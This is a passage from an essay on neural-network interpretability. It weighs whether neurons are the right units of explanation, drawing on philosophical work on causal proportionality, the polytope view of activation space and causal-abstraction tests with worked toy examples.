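Shone and Dunlap also address two other objections to neurons. One is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons at different depths. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That makes neurons easier to work with, but it is no reason to prefer them to other directions. If two output vectors both keep their meaning from layer 10 to layer 20, a mixture of them should too.

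The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Each neuron can therefore have an interpretable role even though no single neuron stores the fact.

### Sorting a neuron's circuits into modes

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job as its role in the model's computation. They argue that how many meanings a neuron has depends on what one counts as a single concept, and that inputs that look unrelated may have something in common once we understand the computation.

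The method starts with a context in which the neuron fires, then traces which earlier neurons drove it and how later neurons used its output. The result is called a subcircuit. The method then clusters subcircuits from different contexts into modes, so that within each mode the neuron interacts with the rest of the model in a similar way. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado", which also ends in "ado".

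The choice of method still matters for a case like the John neuron. The earlier neurons that drive it presumably concern software in one context and religion in the other, while later layers may use its output in the same way in both. If so, clustering would find two modes if it gave more weight to the inputs, but only one if it gave more weight to the later use.

Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, because these have most of the influence on later layers. Ignoring weaker activations could hide a neuron's other jobs, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. But Tigges and colleagues found that removing them has only a modest effect on the model, which makes ignoring them more defensible. They still concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

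They next had AI agents study neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
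- **Writing new text.** Using the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is fairly easy. Suppose half of the passages make the neuron fire, the rest are random, and the description covers only 90% of the cases in which the neuron fires. A judge that makes no other mistakes will miss a tenth of the first half and still be right 95% of the time. A description that is too broad can also do well. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, "places in the western United States" would separate them from random text, though it would wrongly include passages about Utah.

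Simulation is a harder test because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and the score depends on the effect on the model's loss. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.006. Using the description to write new text that activates the neuron shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but it can't rule out other causes.

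### Neurons against random directions

None of these scores shows by itself that neurons are special, because other directions might do as well on the same tests, and high scores might even appear in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard methods that did not correct for the number of spots tested, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions.

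*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features received similar scores whether the SAEs were trained on randomised transformers or on trained ones. The result concerns SAE features, not neurons, but neuron descriptions also need to be compared with descriptions from a randomised model.

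Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of subcircuits, but their headline scores of 95% and 73% are for neurons alone. The argument from privilege depends on the gap between neurons and other directions, which those scores don't measure.

Even a large gap between neurons and random mixtures of them wouldn't show that each neuron has one job. Imagine a layer with four neurons, each of which responds to a different topic with a value of 8. A direction that mixes all four equally, with a weight of ½ on each, has a value of 4 on each of the four topics, so it is much less selective than any single neuron. If each neuron instead responded to two unrelated topics of its own, the mixture would respond to eight, and the neurons would still be much more selective. The gap therefore shows only that neurons are closer to the model's features than an arbitrary axis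 is.

As with circuits, some of the neurons' advantage might come from the sparsity that the nonlinearity creates, which exists to some extent before training. A fairer design would compare neurons with rotated neuron values in both a trained network and an untrained copy. If the neurons' advantage were about the same in both, the nonlinearity alone would explain it. If it were larger in the trained network, that would be evidence that features had moved towards the neuron axes during training.

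Earlier comparisons in image networks disagree. Godfrey and colleagues found an advantage for neurons where a ReLU acted on the layer, but Szegedy and colleagues found none. Neither result shows whether neurons have an advantage in the gated MLPs of a language model.

### Descriptions and the text behind them

Better descriptions don't remove the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, since a neuron could have a job that never comes up in the text researchers use to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection to Goodfire's work. People interpret models partly to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail in the cases that matter most. The post proposes that an explanation should let us predict more about what the model will do than we could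 by reading the prompt.

It also lists kinds of text on which it would like to see neuron descriptions tested:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- nonsense made of random words
- "glitch" tokens and sequences that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that receive special emphasis late in training
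- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

The passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens partly answer the objection, because the descriptions correctly predicted activations on text outside the corpus. But those passages were written to match the descriptions, and the objection is about text that activates a neuron without matching its description. A better test would be to search for such text directly, for instance by having an agent try to make the Colorado neuron fire without mentioning Colorado.

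Reading a neuron's output vector avoids part of the problem, since the vector is fixed in the weights and is the same for a jailbreak as for a news article. The John neuron will push towards or away from "John" whatever the prompt. But it is hard to tell from the weights which unfamiliar prompts will activate it. Fine-tuning provides a related check, because it exposes a model to new data and can also change the weights. Shone and Dunlap conclude from a case study that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, which suggests that a neuron's job can survive at least some changes of data.

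## Whether a privileged basis settles the right grain of explanation

The neuron that writes "John" has one function if we want to explain the model's answer, and two if we want to detect what a text is about. Philosophers of science treat this as a question of explanatory grain, or how fine or coarse the variables in an explanation should be. An explanation of a traffic jam can give the number of cars on the road or the position of every car, and neither is right for every purpose. If the right grain depends on what we want to explain, a fact about the architecture can't settle it alone, because the architecture stays the same whatever we ask.

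### Causes in proportion to their effects

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. His example is a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She pecks at a scarlet target. The proportional explanation is that the target was red. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since she would have pecked at crimson too, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored green.

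Yablo defines proportionality more exactly in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, because Sophie would peck at a red target that wasn't scarlet. Being coloured doesn't screen off redness, because she wouldn't peck at a coloured target that wasn't red. Yablo counts a less specific property as part of a more specific one, so redness is part of scarletness. A cause is proportional if it screens off everything it is part of and none of its own parts screens it off.

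Two candidate causes are compared only when one is part of the other, because almost nothing would qualify as a cause if it had to beat every rival. Yablo estimates that if each comparison were a coin toss, five rivals would have a 98% chance of all eliminating one another. In a neural network, the values in the last layer determine the output regardless of what happened earlier, so without this limit they would screen off every neuron in the earlier layers.

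In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that, roughly, X causes Y in given circumstances if some intervention that changes X from outside would change Y. By this standard the scarlet colour did cause the peck, because changing the target from scarlet to green would have prevented it, but citing scarlet explains the peck less well than citing red.

Woodward's later post *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two faults in causal claims. The first is falsity, which means reporting a dependence that doesn't exist, such as that any coloured target makes Sophie peck. The second is omission, which means leaving out a dependence that does exist, as the claim that scarlet targets make Sophie peck leaves out the other shades of red. Proportionality mainly concerns omission, and a claim can satisfy it to varying degrees.

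Woodward also holds that the best level of description depends partly on what we want to explain. Suppose Sophie pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson. Redness would still be the proportional cause of her pecking, but we would need the exact shade to explain how hard she pecked.

### Objections to proportionality

In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro (2012) reject the proportionality requirement. As *Proportionality* describes their example, a quantity X determines Y, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Under a strict proportionality requirement, that causal claim would be false.

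Neural networks contain many such functions. ReLU returns 0 for both −1 and −5, yet an input of −5 can cause a neuron to be silent. Woodward agrees with the objection and replies that a disproportionate claim can be true. On his view, the claim about −5 is true but omits that any other negative input would have had the same result.

Weslake (2013), in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, likewise argues that proportionality may belong in the theory of explanation rather than the theory of causation. He also describes a problem that this move doesn't solve, which he calls the problem of cheap sufficiency. For any effect, we can define a cause as "one or another of all the things that would have been enough to produce it". This cause is always sufficient and less specific than any ordinary cause, so it counts as more proportional than any of them, but it is uninformative. For a network,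 it would mean explaining an output by saying that the network was in one of the states that produce that output.

Possible solutions include allowing only reasonably natural properties, or only alternatives that work through the same kind of process. Either solution adds a restriction to proportionality.

Proportionality also has trouble ruling out excessive detail. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, considers a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls, but would have stayed up at 20 pounds or less. Woodward's condition gives no reason to prefer an explanation that says only whether the weight is above 20 pounds over one that says how falling depends on the exact weight, because both are accurate and complete. Similarly, a full list of neuron values omits nothing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues more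 generally that the explanations that count as best on the interventionist account are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost vacuous.

Woodward replies that an explanation must display a pattern of dependence, not just imply it. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, which presumably implied superconductivity, but in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand superconductivity. By this standard, a file of a model's weights doesn't yet explain why the model writes "are" instead of "is".

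This reply is weaker for neural networks than for physics. Nobody can derive the stock market from particle physics, but anyone with a model's weights can run the model and print every step. Woodward allows that a derivation may be too hard for people to follow even when it is written out in front of them, so the printout might still count as an explanation. To prefer a shorter account, we have to value simplicity in its own right.

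### Two privileged neurons and one direction

A small example shows how proportionality and privilege can come apart. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two features that are zero or positive, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

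The output $y$ always equals $f_1$, but $h_1$ is active in all three cases. Each neuron has its own ReLU, so the architecture privileges both, yet neither is proportional to $y$. The top two rows have the same value of $h_1$ but different outputs, and the neurons' values change between the top and bottom rows without changing $y$. The direction $h_1 - h_2$ makes the difference to $y$. In Yablo's terms, the fact that $h_1 - h_2 = 1$ is part of the more specific fact that the neurons have the values $(1, 0)$, and the less specific fact screens off the more specific one.

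Citing $h_1 - h_2$ alone is again only trivially sufficient, because $h_1 - h_2$ is $y$ by definition. The explanation becomes informative when we add that this direction tracks $f_1$ and ignores $f_2$. More generally, since the down-projection is a matrix, whatever a layer writes along one output direction depends on a single weighted sum of its neurons. If we want to explain that effect, a direction will be more proportional to it than any one neuron, unless only that neuron contributes to the sum.

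A defender of neurons can reply that the ReLUs have no effect here. The features are never negative, so both neurons act linearly, and the earlier rotation argument still applies to them.

The reply is correct, and it shows that privilege matters only where inputs cross a neuron's threshold. If we let the features be negative, the thresholds start to matter:

| $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_2$ | Active neurons | $y$ |
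|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both | $f_1$ |
| Zero or negative | Positive | $h_2$ | $-f_2$ |
| Positive | Zero or negative | $h_1$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Neither | 0 |

The output still depends on the neurons only through $h_1 - h_2$, but that direction no longer matches $f_1$ for every input. If $f_1 = -3$ and $f_2 = 2$, then $h_1$ receives −1 and outputs 0, so $y$ is −2. To explain why $y$ is −2 and not −3, we have to mention that $h_1$ is below its threshold. This makes the neuron the right unit for explaining that difference, even though the direction is still the right unit for describing what $y$ depends on within the layer.

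Even when inputs cross the thresholds, a single neuron can be the wrong grain of explanation. The earlier pair of neurons that computes an absolute value gives the same output for 3 and −3, so the proportional variable is the sum of their activations.

### Regions of activation space as units

If the meaning of a direction can change at a threshold, we might take the regions between thresholds as the units. Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Each ReLU neuron divides the space of inputs into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into polytopes, which are convex regions with flat sides. Within a polytope the same neurons are always on, so the network acts as a linear map plus a constant.

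The four rows of the last table are four such regions. Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes here are 11, 01, 10 and 00. Regions that share a boundary typically have codes that differ in one digit, so they tend to transform their inputs similarly.

On this view, a direction has a reliable meaning only locally. In one demonstration, Black and colleagues took an image network's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar and multiplied them all by the same number. As the activations grew, the network's answer changed from cougar to cheetah, even though their direction stayed the same. Scaling can change more than how strongly the features are present, because it can push later neurons across their thresholds.

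They also tested three predictions, with mixed results:

- **Regions should have a single meaning.** When they grouped nearby activations in the image network InceptionV1 and in GPT-2, most groups did, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping by spline code also produced meaningful clusters, even though the code records only which neurons are on.
- **Boundaries should separate different meanings.** In a trained image network, boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The gap grew in later layers, and an untrained network did not show it.
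- **Boundaries should mark where a direction stops being reliable.** This was only partly true. When they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries.

The clustering result is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Black and colleagues point out that networks compute fairly smooth functions, so almost any small enough region should have a consistent meaning. They also report that the directions a standard factorisation method found in GPT-2 Small were largely monosemantic, although they had expected these directions to cross many polytope boundaries. Some directions evidently keep their meaning across many regions.

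Polytopes also pose a grain problem because there are far too many of them. Twenty neurons allow over a million on-off patterns. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar transformations, though they are unsure whether the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The approach is also harder to extend to transformers, because smooth activation functions blur the boundaries between polytopes and attention multiplies activations from different tokens together.

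In the polytope view, neurons set the boundaries between regions, so a privileged basis shows where the network's behaviour can change. It doesn't show which of those changes matter for a given question, or which regions are similar enough to group together.

### Too coarse and too fine

A neuron can have the wrong grain in two ways, and both depend on the effect we want to explain.

A neuron is too coarse if it serves several features that the explanation needs to keep apart. Two situations can then give the neuron the same value but differ in the effect being explained. This happens to $h_1$ in the top two rows of the first table. The "John" neuron is too coarse for detecting topics.

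A single neuron is too fine a unit if many neurons jointly carry one feature. We can then change one neuron's value and adjust the others so that the effect stays the same. For example, moving $(h_1, h_2)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ leaves $y$ unchanged, so $h_1$ is both too coarse and too fine as an explanation of $y$. Single neurons in the Texas circuit also seem to have been too fine, since Arora and colleagues described its reasoning steps using small groups of neurons.

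A neuron that is too coarse needs dividing, as in the method that splits its weights into vocabulary channels, while neurons that are too fine need grouping, as in the factorisation method of Shafran and colleagues. Their weekday neurons show why the architecture doesn't determine which groups to form. The core group shared by all seven days is about the right size for explaining why GPT-2 names a day of the week at all, but explaining why it names Thursday also requires the neurons specific to that day. All these neurons are privileged in the same way, so the right group depends on what we want to explain.

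### Testing a grouping by intervention

We need a way to check whether a proposed grouping is real. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed one called causal abstraction. We write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, match each of its variables to some part of the network, and check that intervening on a variable has the same effects as intervening on the matching part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains and criticises this method.

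The usual test is an interchange intervention. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a second input, the source.
2. Copy the part that supposedly carries a variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The share of trials in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

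In the toy network, the algorithm could be "store $f_1$ in a variable $v$, then output $v$". Take $(f_1, f_2) = (0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 0)$ as the source. The algorithm's output after the swap is 1, so the network's should be too:

| Copied from the source | New $(h_1, h_2)$ | $y$ | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ only | (1, 1) | 0 | No |
| $h_1 - h_2$, keeping $h_1 + h_2$ | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | Yes |
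| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |

$h_1$ fails the test, but the direction and the pair of neurons each pass. Suppose we add a second output, $z = h_2$, which gives the value of $f_2$ and should stay at 1 when we replace only $f_1$. Copying both neurons makes $z$ equal 0, and copying the direction makes it 0.5, so both now fail. The swap succeeds if we use $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2$ as coordinates, replacing the first and keeping the second. The neuron values are then $(2, 1)$, so $y = 1$ and $z = 1$. But these coordinates aren't at right angles, so no rotation of the neuron axes could produce them. Whether the algorithm passes therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we allow.

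Early versions of the method matched each variable to its own set of neurons. A later version, distributed alignment search, first learns an alignment map that converts the neuron values into new coordinates, then matches variables to those coordinates. Geiger and colleagues used rotations for this map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has a state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table, matching each hidden state to the input that produced it and replacing that state with one that gives the output the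 algorithm requires.

Their experiments show that one can learn such maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way: both pairs equal, or both unequal. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved it almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones go with each variable. It generally did worst.
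- Rotations worked well in early layers, but for the algorithms that store whether a pair is equal, accuracy fell sharply in the third.
- Nonlinear maps were nearly perfect for those algorithms in every layer. The most complex also achieved over 80% on a network with random weights.

Another task was to complete sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". With a nonlinear map, the algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. With rotations, accuracy in the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

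The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in its training data, so testing on new kinds of input offers some protection. Sutter and colleagues still conclude that there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They think rotations are reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model represents the relevant features linearly.

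### Neurons as the permitted variables

A privileged basis might supply the missing restriction. If we allowed only groups of neurons, we would choose neurons instead of training a map, so there would be no map in which a computation could be hidden. By contrast, a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, and a rotation of 1,024 coordinates has over half a million.

Justifying this restriction takes more than architectural privilege. Sutter and colleagues say the identity map assumes that neurons form a privileged basis for encoding information, so that each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. Whether this holds depends on what the network has learned. In the toy network with two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$ share $h_1$, so no grouping of neurons passes the test, even though the network computes both features correctly. The failure would then be due more to the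 restriction than to the network.

Neurons could still serve as the default units of explanation. An explanation in terms of directions would then have to be more accurate than one in terms of neurons, by enough to justify its extra parameters. The architecture provides a starting point for that comparison, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy each extra parameter should add.

The best case for neurons on these grounds is practical. Interventions need variables that we can set, and we can set one neuron exactly without changing the others in its layer. Together, the neurons also reproduce the layer with no error, unlike a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues add that a problem with learned features is splitting, in which one feature breaks into several narrower ones. The grain of an explanation based on learned features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher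 chose.

Researchers interpreting a model don't choose how many neurons it has, but that doesn't make the number of neurons the right number of units for explaining it. Designers choose a layer's width largely to limit computation, as Shazeer did with SwiGLU.

Rotated axes share most of these advantages. If we rotate the neuron values, we can set each new coordinate separately and recover the layer without error. So exact reconstruction is a reason to prefer neurons to a learned dictionary, but not to rotated axes.

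In a ReLU layer, the privileged basis gives neurons one advantage over rotated axes, which is that setting one neuron to zero or any positive value can't make an activation negative. Suppose the toy network's neurons are at $(1, 1)$ and we set $h_1 - h_2$ to 3 while keeping $h_1 + h_2$ at 2. The result is $(2.5, -0.5)$, which no input can produce, because ReLU never returns a negative number. Setting one neuron can still create a combination of activations that never occurs in practice, and the advantage mostly disappears in SwiGLU models, whose neurons can take large values of either sign.

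In those models, neurons' main remaining advantage over a learned rotation is that nobody has to choose or train their axes. A learned rotation can fit the test by accident in many more ways, so a group of neurons that passes is more convincing. But even 16 neurons contain 12,870 groups of eight, and a layer of a large language model has thousands of neurons. A search through enough groups could also find one that passes by luck, so it needs the same controls as a learned map: an untrained copy of the network, and inputs unlike those used to choose the group.
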